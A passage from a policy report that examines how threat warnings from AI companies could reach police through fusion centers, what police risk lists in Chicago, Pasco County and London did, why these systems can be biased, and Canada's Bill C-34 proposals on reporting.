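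Justia's *Gill v. DOJ, No. 17-16107 (9th Cir. 2019)* (2019) summarises the court's reasoning. Judges could review the standard because it had legal and practical effects. The plaintiffs were troubled by how much discretion the standard left analysts, but that discretion helped the government win, because it meant the standard was not the kind of rule that requires public comment. The court also accepted the government's explanation that police SARs differ from criminal intelligence.

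The government's distinction makes sense for a raw tip, because police can't be expected to have reasonable suspicion before they look into it. It is less convincing once an analyst has vetted the tip and shared it across the country. The plaintiffs made this point in ACLU's *Appellants Brief* (2017), arguing that people involved in the initiative understood vetted reports to be criminal intelligence. Part 23 defines criminal intelligence as evaluated information about people whom police reasonably suspect. If reports about everyone else fall outside that definition, the people with the least evidence against them lose the regulation's protection. The case concerned administrative law, so the ruling did not settle whether keeping such reports violates the Constitution.

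### What the reports have achieved

The most detailed public review of fusion centers' reporting was published in 2012 by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. It covered 610 draft intelligence reports based on information from the centers over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had cancelled 188 of them, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might have violated privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, 94 had some connection to terrorism. The investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. DHS could not establish how much federal money had gone to the centers, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

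The subcommittee also described a case in which two accurate records led to a false conclusion. In 2011 the Illinois fusion center reported that hackers in Russia had broken a water utility's pump. The pump had failed, and someone had logged in to the control system from Russia months earlier. But that person was a contractor on holiday there, and a phone call to him would have cleared up the mistake.

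The subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report's findings and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases" (Dansky, 2012). The review covered only one kind of written report, so it would have missed other help, such as an analyst finding an address for a detective. Supporters often cite the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. Colorado's fusion center assisted the FBI, but agents were already investigating him, so the case is evidence that a center can help with a known suspect, not that it can discover an unknown one.

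Later audits have not produced the missing evidence. In 2013 GAO found that federal agencies lacked measures of what police SARs had led to, such as arrests or thwarted attacks. In a separate audit of the DHS intelligence office, which supports the centers, GAO made seven recommendations, including one for procedures to complete oversight work that law and policy already required. In 2022 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, called for much stronger federal oversight of the centers and collected examples of the centers' reports on protesters. Those examples are good evidence of abuse but cannot show how common it is.

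Supporters of fusion centers point to individual successes and critics point to individual abuses, but neither side has overall counts. The subcommittee's finding is the strongest evidence on either side because its staff read every report of one type instead of selecting cases, but those reports predate most of the current system.

### Online criticism of data centers

A December 2025 bulletin shows how lawful speech can enter this system. In it, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, warned that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centers. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* reports that the center sent the bulletin to police agencies through the national network. The center's analysts acknowledged having no specific information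 about plans to attack data centers in the area.

Some of the material would worry most readers. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes an anonymous thread in which someone asked how to disable an entire data center and others suggested explosives. Much of the rest was weaker evidence of a threat. One item was a Facebook meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centers. According to the bulletin, commenters under the meme had discussed a proposed Amazon site as a potential target, but The Intercept found versions of it elsewhere that were unrelated to any particular building. Another item was a blog post that borrowed a war against machines from the novel *Dune* and urged readers to attack, but named no target.

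Most troublingly, along with small acts of vandalism, the analysts listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts or protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" as signs that the danger was growing. Such signs are almost useless for finding an attacker. In a Gallup poll that The Intercept cites, seven in ten Americans opposed having data centers nearby. Even if every future attacker shared that opinion, its likelihood ratio would be only about 1.4. A detailed discussion of how to destroy a building is far rarer, and so more informative.

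The police replied that the center respects people's right to express opinions and advocate peacefully. A spokesman, Sgt. Eric Gripp, said its assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not characterise lawful speech as criminal. Analysts can mention a protest without accusing the protesters of anything, and police may need to know about one to manage traffic. But the police did not explain in their reply why complaints about electricity bills would indicate a risk from violent extremists. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin "a very dangerous attempt" to present protected speech as something more sinister.

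These posts could reach police across the country without any officer suspecting anyone of a crime. Analysts searched public social media, which fusion centers treat as a normal source. Major County Sheriffs of America's *MCSA NFCA Presentation* lists identifying public-safety risks "either past, present, or anticipated" among the purposes of such searches, and almost any angry post could suggest an anticipated risk. The analysts then sent out the posts in a bulletin, grouped under a heading about extremism. Officers who read it see the posts without the jokes and arguments that surrounded them online.

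Part 23 restricts what police can keep about the political views of individuals and groups, but a center may argue that a general bulletin is not a criminal-intelligence file. A similar distinction kept the reports in *Gill* outside the regulation. If the bulletin later leads an officer to open a file on someone who shared the meme, the file would contain that person's name and political opinion.

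People who expect police scrutiny may stop speaking, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Hetznecker feared that it would discourage discussion of what data centers do to local communities. There is some evidence that surveillance changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance in June 2013. Penney studied reading rather than protest, and the surveillance Snowden revealed was much better known than a fusion center's bulletins, so the effect in Philadelphia may be smaller or absent.

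Police bulletins that include people's posts are difficult to challenge in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the US Army's collection of information about lawful political activity because the plaintiffs had shown only that the programme discouraged them from speaking, without a more specific harm. Someone whose post appears in a bulletin could face the same problem unless police later question them or damage their reputation.

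Police cannot ignore angry posts. Before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, analysts at Washington's fusion center noticed online talk of violence and tried to warn other agencies. The warning was right, even though many people who posted similar things stayed at home. Analysts can reduce the harm to lawful speakers by reporting posts that mention weapons, targets and travel and leaving out those that only express a common opinion.

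### Federal support and rules in 2026

Part 23 remains in force. CustomsMobile's *Criminal Intelligence Systems Operating Policies*, a copy of the federal regulations checked in June 2026, still dates its text to 1993. Federal support for the centers has become uncertain, however. Government Executive (2025) reported in July that DHS planned to cut its intelligence office to 275 people and wanted to send around 80 of them to fusion centers, about one per center.

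Police organisations protested. Four associations, including the one that represents fusion centers, wrote in a letter obtained by ABC News that the office's embedded staff and communication platforms were vital for understanding threats in real time. Sheriffs' leaders told Congress that the office was a critical partner for many centers, according to CBS News. Because these groups receive the office's help, their praise is weak evidence that the help prevents attacks, but they are well placed to know which tasks would stop if the staff left.

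It is unclear how many staff have gone. Raw Story's *Trump's deep-state crusade just gutted terrorism security* (2026) covers a July report in which Senate Democrats accused the administration of weakening intelligence agencies through mass firings, budget cuts and transfers to immigration enforcement. The senators are political opponents of the president, and their complaint covers much more than fusion centers. Funding is also uncertain. States have paid for part of the centers' work with grants from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Grawert and Abazajian (2026) criticise cancelled grants and staff cuts at the agency in *Administration’s Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and Staff Threaten American Communities*, but they focus on disaster relief.

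Federal agencies have also shown interest in the kind of speech that concerned the Philadelphia analysts. Gizmodo describes FBI and DHS reports on "anti-tech extremists" and links them to a September 2025 presidential memorandum that treated anti-capitalist and anti-American views as signs of domestic terrorism. The timing is consistent with the memorandum having prompted the Philadelphia bulletin, but no public evidence shows that it did.

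### Whether AI companies' warnings reach the centers

No fusion center appears to have publicly confirmed that it receives referrals from an AI company. OpenAI says only that it notifies "law enforcement". The OECD records that the company contacted the FBI in the Florida stalking case. Anthropic reported the threat against its chief executive to San Francisco police.

NCRIC would be an obvious place to send them because it serves the region where both companies have their headquarters and has already built a system for social media companies. In the system the Bureau of Justice Assistance paper describes, approved company employees report threats to life through an online form, and a partner organisation takes over after hours. Analysts try to identify the writer, search existing records, and decide whether to ask the company for more data under the emergency exception in federal law. They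 then alert the police force responsible for the place where the threat arose. Few of these threats qualify as police SARs.

NCRIC also gives companies limited feedback, such as whether police contacted the person, provided help or made an arrest. This would be enough for OpenAI and Anthropic to start counting the outcomes of their referrals. The paper calls the process effective but gives no such count. It also says that the growth in online threats had placed an extraordinary burden on the analysts, and that companies needed training to send more complete reports.

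A warning from an AI company could also reach a fusion center through the FBI. The bureau's national call centre can send a threat to a fusion center through eGuardian while notifying the local FBI office. By late February 2021, it had sent more than 1,000 threats this way to 23 state and local partners. The call centre does this only if it has identified a suspect, victim or witness, which keeps anonymous threats from adding to local analysts' work.

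The Delaware Valley center was one of those partners. If OpenAI told the FBI about a Philadelphia user who wrote about burning down a data center, the warning could reach the office that produced the bulletin. An analyst there might think the bulletin corroborated the warning, although it contains no information about that user. OpenAI would also be reporting a threat to the kind of building its business depends on.

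## Police risk lists and unequal policing

Some police forces have combined their records into lists of people they expect to be involved in crime. Chicago, London and Pasco County in Florida each kept such a list for years and then abandoned it. None of the three lists is known to have used warnings from AI companies, but they show what could happen to a warning that police add to a person's risk score.

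### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department sent its commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. A statistical model ranked people by their links to homicide victims. Someone had a direct link if police had arrested them together with a person who was later killed, and an indirect link if the connection was through a third person. Staff then adjusted the ranking using police intelligence.

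Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. The department would not choose people for the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories. Over the following year, the listed people were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although only nine of them were. The department attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects when investigating shootings, although the model had been designed to predict who would be killed.

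Commanders received almost no guidance on how to help the people on the list, and most simply told officers to contact them more often. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have a contact card, which records an encounter with an officer. Arrests overall did not rise significantly. Officers may have met these people more often or only filled in more cards, but either way, being listed led to more police records about them.

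The model did find people in unusual danger. Three of the 426 people listed were killed within a year, or 0.7%, compared with 0.003% of residents without a criminal record. But the other 423 survived the year, and the three deaths were a small share of the city's 405 homicides. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a useful prediction, but nobody outside the development team seems to have checked it. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five.

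By July 2018 the list had grown to 399,412 people, because the department scored everyone it had arrested in the four years before the calculation. The list could include someone arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim whom police had never arrested. The fifth version based a person's score on their age at their latest arrest, their arrests for violence, drugs and weapons, their gang affiliation, any recent trend in their involvement in crime, and the times they had been shot or assaulted. An arrest raised the score even if prosecutors dropped the case or a jury acquitted.

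The department also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could stay out of trouble for more than two years without the score officers saw changing. All sworn officers could look up the scores, and some wrote them into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. One commander estimated that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data identified 16% as confirmed members. The department shut down the programme on 1 November 2019.

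Black people made up 77% of the original list but only about a third of Chicago's population. They also made up about 77% of the much larger group with arrest links to homicide victims, from which the researchers drew their comparisons. Most of the disparity was therefore already in the records before anyone ranked them.

### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County used its list to decide whose homes deputies should visit. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), found that the office's computer system gave people points for being arrested, even when the charges were dropped, and for being a suspect. It raised the scores of people who appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the results by hand and chose about 100 "prolific offenders".

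Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on these and other targets in five years. They went at least 21 times in under five months to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only arrest was for stealing motorised bicycles from carports. More than once they acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble, but said they had to keep coming because he was on the list.

The visits gave deputies new offences to record. A former corporal, who is suing the sheriff's office, said that when families would not cooperate, his team looked for overgrown grass or missing house numbers. Body-camera footage supports his account. It shows a deputy telling a mother that the office's policy was to enforce "every single violation" at homes where somebody was committing crimes. She had been arrested that day after a dispute that began with questions about her son.

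The Pasco Sheriff's Office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts, but the Tampa Bay Times found a similar fall in the seven largest neighbouring jurisdictions. In the newspaper's *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office replied that this might show how well the approach worked wherever police used it. But four of the seven jurisdictions told the newspaper that they did not use algorithms to pick out priority offenders.

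Four residents sued. In *Taylor v. Nocco* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in August that the written policy was not unconstitutional on its face, but left for trial whether deputies had violated the residents' rights in practice. One unresolved question was whether the office had properly told people that they or their children were on the list.

The parties settled that December for $105,000. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states that some checks went beyond the ordinary freedom anyone has to knock on a door, and that they "directly and substantially interfered" with family relationships. The sheriff promised not to resume a similar programme. In *Case Closed*, Wilson (2024), writing for the residents' lawyers, calls the agreement an admission that the programme violated the Constitution. That is a fair reading of the statements about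 the visits, but the agreement also records that the sheriff denies liability.

Pasco County's list was unequal mainly in how it treated young people. The Tampa Bay Times found no sign that the list disproportionately targeted any race in the overwhelmingly white county. But at least one in ten targets was under 18, and the sheriff's office counted juvenile records the same as adult ones. A later part of the newspaper's *Targeted* series reported that the office could also see schoolchildren's grades and attendance.

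### London's Gangs Violence Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Violence Matrix after the 2011 riots to rank suspected gang members by the harm they might do and to identify possible victims. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the database in 2018. Its *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* explains that the database had a valid purpose but that the police used it unlawfully. They did not properly distinguish victims from offenders and shared the data more widely than necessary.

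An official at another agency could therefore mistake a teenager whom a gang had attacked for a gang member. Amnesty International UK found that housing associations and schools were among those receiving information. Some police units kept informal lists of people who no longer met the criteria for the Matrix, according to ITPro's *ICO says Metropolitan Police breached data protection laws with Gangs Matrix*, so officers might still treat someone removed from the main database as a gang member. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with gangs matrix enforcement notice* reports that the regulator also found years without effective central oversight or audit.

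Black people made up 78% of those on London's Gangs Matrix but about 13% of the city's population. This disparity alone does not prove police bias, since some groups may be more exposed to gang violence than others. But the police had never assessed the Matrix's effect on equality, so they had little evidence to rule out bias.

The Metropolitan Police removed 374 people from the Gangs Matrix after the regulator's order and said the Matrix had "saved lives", according to BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix*. A review for the mayor led to further removals. In 2022, facing a lawsuit, the police agreed to redesign the system and removed more than 1,100 people, Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix* reported. These removals suggest that many people had been on the list without good reason. The police stopped using the Matrix on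 13 February 2024 and planned to destroy the data a year later.

### How police attention creates records

If police go somewhere more often, they will record more crime there, and those records can then justify more visits. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop mathematically. The model is about places, but the same reasoning can apply to people.

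In the simplest version of the model, one officer covers two areas and visits one of them each day. The choice is random, weighted by the crimes already on record, so an area with 90% of the records gets 90% of the visits. The model assumes that the officer finds crime at its true rate, the data contain only a count of crimes, and nobody else reports any. The first assumption is generous to the police because it rules out officers looking harder for crime in one area than in the other.

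Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits. If one area starts with 90% of the records, the officer will visit it about 900 times in the first 1,000 days and record about 90 crimes there, compared with about 10 in the other. The new records seem to confirm that the first area has nine times as much crime. The long-run split of visits depends on the starting records and chance, and the model cannot determine from these records that the crime rates are equal.

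A small real difference in crime between the two areas can make the result more extreme. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the model will eventually send the officer to the second area every day.

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. Suppose one of two areas has three times as much crime as the other and should therefore get 75% of the visits. If residents' reports reflect the true rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the formula in the paper gives that area about 82% of the visits, which is still too many but far from all of them.

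Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a share of the records of crimes that officers discover in each area, in proportion to how often they visit it. In the example with equal crime rates, the police would randomly drop 90% of the 90 records from the first area and 10% of the 10 from the second, leaving nine from each and correctly showing equal rates. When they simulated policing in Oakland, California, this correction brought the predictions close to the estimated rates of drug use. They warn that it may fail if officers or residents report crime more readily in some areas than others, which is likely in a real city.

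Chicago provides some evidence of the same loop for individuals, since being on the list led to more contact cards. The evidence is incomplete because the score did not use contact cards. It did use arrests, but those did not clearly increase. Pasco's rules made a loop easier to start, because a visit that led to a police report could help raise the person's score.

A referral from an AI company could also start a feedback loop if police record a visit that found nothing and later count that record as support for a second flag. Police could reduce this effect by counting complaints from victims and neighbours separately from records that exist only because officers went to look. They could not simply copy the correction used for predictions about places, which discards records at random, because it might delete the one entry that mattered about a dangerous person.

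### Equal flags and unequal records

Unequal police records can also lead to unequal treatment, even when the software's flags are equally accurate for different groups. Suppose two groups of users are the same size and equally dangerous. In each group, the software flags 50 future attackers and 10,000 harmless people. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhoods more heavily, so its members are four times as likely to have a record, whether or not they are dangerous. Officers escalate every flagged person with a record.

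| Illustrative numbers | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless people with a record | 400 (4%) | 100 (1%) |
| Attackers flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Attackers with a record | 20 (40%) | 5 (10%) |
| Share of escalated people who are attackers | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Police would escalate 400 innocent people in the first group and 100 in the second, although the two groups are equally dangerous. They would also rank more attackers lower in the second group, because 45 of its 50 flagged attackers have no record, compared with 30 in the first.

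An auditor who checked only precision would find nothing wrong, because 4.8% of the people police escalated in each group are attackers. To find the problem, the auditor would have to count, for each group, the harmless people police escalated and the attackers they missed.

Setting a higher threshold for the heavily policed group to make the list fairer would also mean missing more of that group's attackers, whose victims may well live in the same neighbourhoods. A better remedy is to use records that depend less on patrols. A neighbour's report of a threat with a gun is more informative than several street stops, although people who distrust the police may be less willing to report threats.

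### Dialect, language and religion

The illustration assumes that the software makes the same number of mistakes about each group. If it wrongly flagged twice as many harmless people in the heavily policed group, police would escalate 800 of them instead of 400.

Research on other kinds of moderation software gives reason to expect such differences. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Part of the problem came from the human labels in the training data. Labellers marked fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when the researchers told them the dialect.

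Large language models can also react to dialect when the text doesn't mention race. In a study published in Nature in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models statements by hypothetical defendants and asked for a verdict. The models convicted about 69% of those who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard American English, even though the statements had nothing to do with a crime. That gap is smaller than the one Sap and colleagues found, but a gap like it is troubling in a system that judges whether someone is dangerous.

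In 2021, Abubakar Abid and colleagues asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to continue a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place. Of 100 continuations, 66 involved violence, and the number was much lower for most other religious groups. This shows an association between Muslims and violence in text the model wrote, which may not carry over to how a model judges text that a Muslim user wrote.

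A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Facebook and Instagram had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. At the time, Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

A translation error has already led to a wrongful arrest. In 2017, Haaretz reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted "good morning" in Arabic beside a photograph of himself with a bulldozer. Facebook's software had translated the words into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and police released him after a few hours.

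These studies involve older systems, and newer models may handle dialect and context much better. No AI company appears to have published error rates for its violence flags by dialect, language or religion. A company could test its software fairly cheaply by writing the same harmless message in several dialects and languages and counting how many versions the software flags. It would also need to test real threats, because software that handles a language poorly may miss threats written in it.

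### Police visits to people with mental illness

A mistaken referral is especially dangerous when it sends police to someone in a mental-health crisis. The Washington Post, which has counted fatal police shootings in the United States since 2015, found that about one in five of the people killed had a mental illness. It did not count visits that ended safely, so its figures cannot show how risky a single visit is.

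Officers may use force even when they know that a person is ill. In April 2025, police in Port St. Lucie, Florida, shot dead Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, after he ran at them with a knife. He had come to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. According to The New York Times, his father had called the police, told them that his son was mentally ill and asked them to bring non-lethal weapons. An AI company that warns police about a user may be less able than Taylor's father to describe the person's condition, because it may know only what the user has typed.

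OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy cannot keep all suicidal users away from the police, because some also threaten other people, as the Brazilian farmer allegedly did.

Repeated police visits can cause harm even without violence. Wojtecki collapsed one night a few hours after deputies visited, and an emergency-room doctor thought anxiety was the likely cause. Matthew Lott, another Pasco target, killed himself six weeks after a check. State juvenile-justice officials had noted at least seven times that he was hurting himself or having suicidal thoughts, and the sheriff's office had access to part of that file. His mother did not know why he had taken his life, and the office said it would be irresponsible to blame its programme. The public evidence does not establish the cause, but deputies kept visiting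 Lott even though records available to the office contained information about his suicide risk.

In 2019 the same office announced plans to monitor people who had repeatedly been committed to psychiatric hospitals. Such monitoring makes treatment a reason for suspicion and may discourage people from seeking help. Schools can make a similar mistake. A federal settlement required Pasco's school district to end discrimination against students with disabilities in threat assessments, referrals to police and the use of Florida's law on involuntary psychiatric examination, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*.

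People who are often ill are likely to have long police files because relatives and neighbours call for help. An officer can easily mistake those calls for corroboration of an AI company's warning.

### Whether scores are fairer than officers' judgement

Pasco's sheriff's office defended its programme by saying that objective data reduced bias. A reasonable argument for this is that officers already decide whom to take seriously, often for reasons that nobody writes down, whereas a score applies the same rules to everyone. Outsiders can also test those rules and ask the police to change them. Chicago's inspector general could identify the flaws in the city's scores partly because the inputs were on record.

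The three lists are also a poor test of consistent rules, because officials used a lot of discretion over them. Staff in Chicago adjusted the first ranking, and analysts in Pasco made the final choice by hand. Pasco later dropped its scores and introduced a list of "focused offenders" that uses no objective scoring, which may be harder to audit.

London's replacement for the Matrix, the Violence Harm Assessment, is a better test of stricter rules. It scores people by their offences and limits how long they stay on it, and the police do not share the information with partner agencies. But Ffrench and Whitfield report that 67% of the people on it in May 2024 were Black, and that the police could not explain why. Ffrench founded one of the groups that sued over the Matrix, but the figure comes from the police. It is lower than the Matrix's 78%, so stricter rules may have helped a little, but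 they cannot remove a disparity that comes from the offence records.

Field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, support the claim that software can predict crime more accurately than analysts. Mohler et al. (2015) found that a model correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts did, and that patrols using its forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Some of the researchers had helped develop the software. A 2018 follow-up by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when Los Angeles police used the model and days when they used analysts' maps. This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts had, but it does not show that either method was fair. The software also forecast crime by place, not by person, so a mistake would send a patrol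 to the wrong street rather than to somebody's home.

To test scores fairly on AI companies' warnings, researchers would give the same referrals to officers with a score and officers without one. They would then compare how many harmless people each group escalated and how many dangerous people it missed. They could not use later arrests to decide who had been dangerous, because officers would watch the escalated people more closely. Evidence that does not depend on police attention, such as a victim's report or an attack, would be better, but attacks are so rare that the researchers would need many thousands of referrals. In the meantime, they could use invented cases that differ only in the user's dialect, religion or neighbourhood, and check whether the officers' decisions or the scores change.

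## Proposals for routing AI warnings to the authorities

Governments, lawyers and researchers have proposed four main ways of getting AI companies' warnings to people who can act on them. Companies could decide for themselves what to report, under rules they must publish. The law could require them to report certain threats to the police. An independent body could receive the reports first and pass on only the serious ones. Or companies could direct people in crisis to counsellors and contact the police only about credible threats to others. Canada's Bill C-34, which a parliamentary committee was still studying in early December 2026, combines published rules with referrals to crisis services.

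| Design | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Who can check police records | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The company's published criteria | Police | Police, after the referral | Outsiders can criticise the criteria |
| Legal duty | A threshold in law | Police | Police, after the report | All companies apply the same threshold |
| Triage body | A threshold in law, which could be lower | The body, which passes on serious cases | The body, if the law gives it access | Police never receive the weakest reports |
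| Crisis support or police | Signs of a crisis, or a credible threat to others | A crisis service or police | Police only | People who need help stay out of police files |

### Company discretion with published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic already decide for themselves which users to report, and OpenAI has published its criteria. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist argues that the law should require such openness. Companies would have to disclose the standards they use to escalate a case beyond a flag or a ban, and publish yearly totals of what they give the authorities. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Geist notes that after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out how their policy worked.

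Geist opposes requiring companies to report more. He writes that a reporting duty would have companies monitor what people tell a chatbot, whereas most debates about regulating AI concern what the chatbot tells people. He also expects that the same standards would spread to emails, text messages and stored documents, because technology companies handle almost everything people write.

Publishing the rules takes little effort, and it would have given Canadians a chance to object to OpenAI's old threshold before the attack. But readers can't tell from a total, such as OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter, whether the referrals were justified. Publishing totals could also encourage over-reporting. If one company published 20 referrals and a similar rival published 800, the first might start sending weaker cases to avoid looking careless.

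In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Robert Diab, a law professor in British Columbia, also prefers to leave the decision with companies, but he wants governments to negotiate voluntary standards with them and involve police and mental-health experts. He cites assurances that Solomon obtained from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March 2026. One was that the company would review past cases under its new protocols, a review that O'Leary's letter of 26 February had not mentioned. It could find other dangerous users whom the company had banned without telling anyone. But the assurance is hard to enforce, and outsiders cannot judge it unless OpenAI publishes its findings.

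The Canadian government has since concluded that voluntary action is not enough, arguing in its overview *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* that such action has not kept pace with the scale, speed and severity of online harms.

### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026. The bill covers AI chatbots that the public in Canada can use and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. Cabinet would decide how many users a chatbot must have before its duties apply, and could add smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk.

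Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission. Section 17 would require the commission to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, what they should send and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test is broader than OpenAI's because the risk does not have to be imminent. It could cover a user like Jesse Van Rootselaar, whose attack came almost eight months after OpenAI banned her.

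Under section 58, each company would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan that describes its criteria for notifying police, "if any". The plan would also have to include the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The company would have to publish the plan, but without the circumstances or anything else about a notification that could prejudice an investigation. This is close to what Geist asked for. The words "if any" suggest that a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. The section also doesn't require companies to report how any case ended.

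The bill partly addresses Geist's fear that reporting standards would spread to all private writing. Section 11 exempts private messages on social media from companies' duties, but it has no equivalent exemption for chatbots. The duties would therefore cover a planned attack described to a chatbot but not one described to a friend in a private social media chat. One possible justification is that a friend can raise the alarm, while a chatbot user may have told no one else. But many people treat a chatbot as a diary and may expect more privacy there than in a message to a friend.

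By 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, can largely decide which amendments succeed.

The hearings have focused mostly on a ban on social media accounts for children under 16. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) supports the bill's general duty to act responsibly but counts 50 key decisions that it leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. The threshold for contacting police is an important example, since members of Parliament are voting before anyone has written the guidelines on it. During the debate, a Conservative MP cited the government's estimate that the regulator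 would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could make rules or give guidance (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Even if the bill became law in early 2027, the guidelines might not appear until 2028.

### Whether the penalties would cause over-reporting

A company that broke the Act could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately. Defying an order from the Commission would be an offence punishable by a fine of up to $20 million or 5% of revenue.

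The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group, wants Parliament to reject the bill. Writing for the group, Hannaford (2026) argues that severe penalties and unclear duties will lead companies to "retain more, monitor more, disclose more". The group makes the same case in an Epoch Times opinion article, predicting that companies will pass more conversations to police to avoid penalties.

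The prediction about disclosure is the weakest of the three. The penalties apply to companies that break the Act, its regulations or the Commission's orders. The guidelines on notifying police are none of these, so a company would not face a penalty just for never contacting the police. The "crying wolf" model of bank reporting depends on a fine for staying silent, which the bill does not contain. Hannaford also wonders whether the crisis services in section 51 might include the police, but that section requires the chatbot only to direct the user to a service, not the company to send the conversation anywhere.

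The critics still have reason to worry about future regulations and lawsuits. Section 52 would make companies take any measures that regulations set for users who express an intention to kill or injure. On its face, this is broad enough for a future regulation to make reporting to police compulsory, and the 3% penalty would then apply to companies that failed to report. A court hearing a victim's lawsuit might also treat the guidelines as the standard a careful company should meet.

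Hannaford's argument about monitoring is stronger. Under Section 12, companies do not have to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot can interrupt a suicidal user only if software checks every message for signs of suicidal thinking. These checks do not require a human reader or a permanent record. However, companies must keep records that show whether they are complying, and they can avoid a penalty by proving that they took proper care. Both rules give companies a reason to store more about conversations the software flagged, including those that turned out to be harmless.

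### A legal duty to report threats to police

After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not change its practices. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when companies should contact police. Neither was necessarily calling for a duty to report every threat, and the federal government chose guidelines instead.

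The best argument for a duty to report is that a company has commercial reasons not to. A referral can upset customers and draw attention to what people do with its product. If OpenAI's managers did overrule their safety staff before Tumbler Ridge, as a survivor's lawyers allege, a duty would have taken the decision away from the people with the most to lose commercially. It would also mean that the same message led to the same result on every chatbot. Supporters can point out, as Diab acknowledges, that Canadian law already requires reports from doctors who suspect child abuse, banks that notice suspicious transactions and internet providers that find child abuse material.

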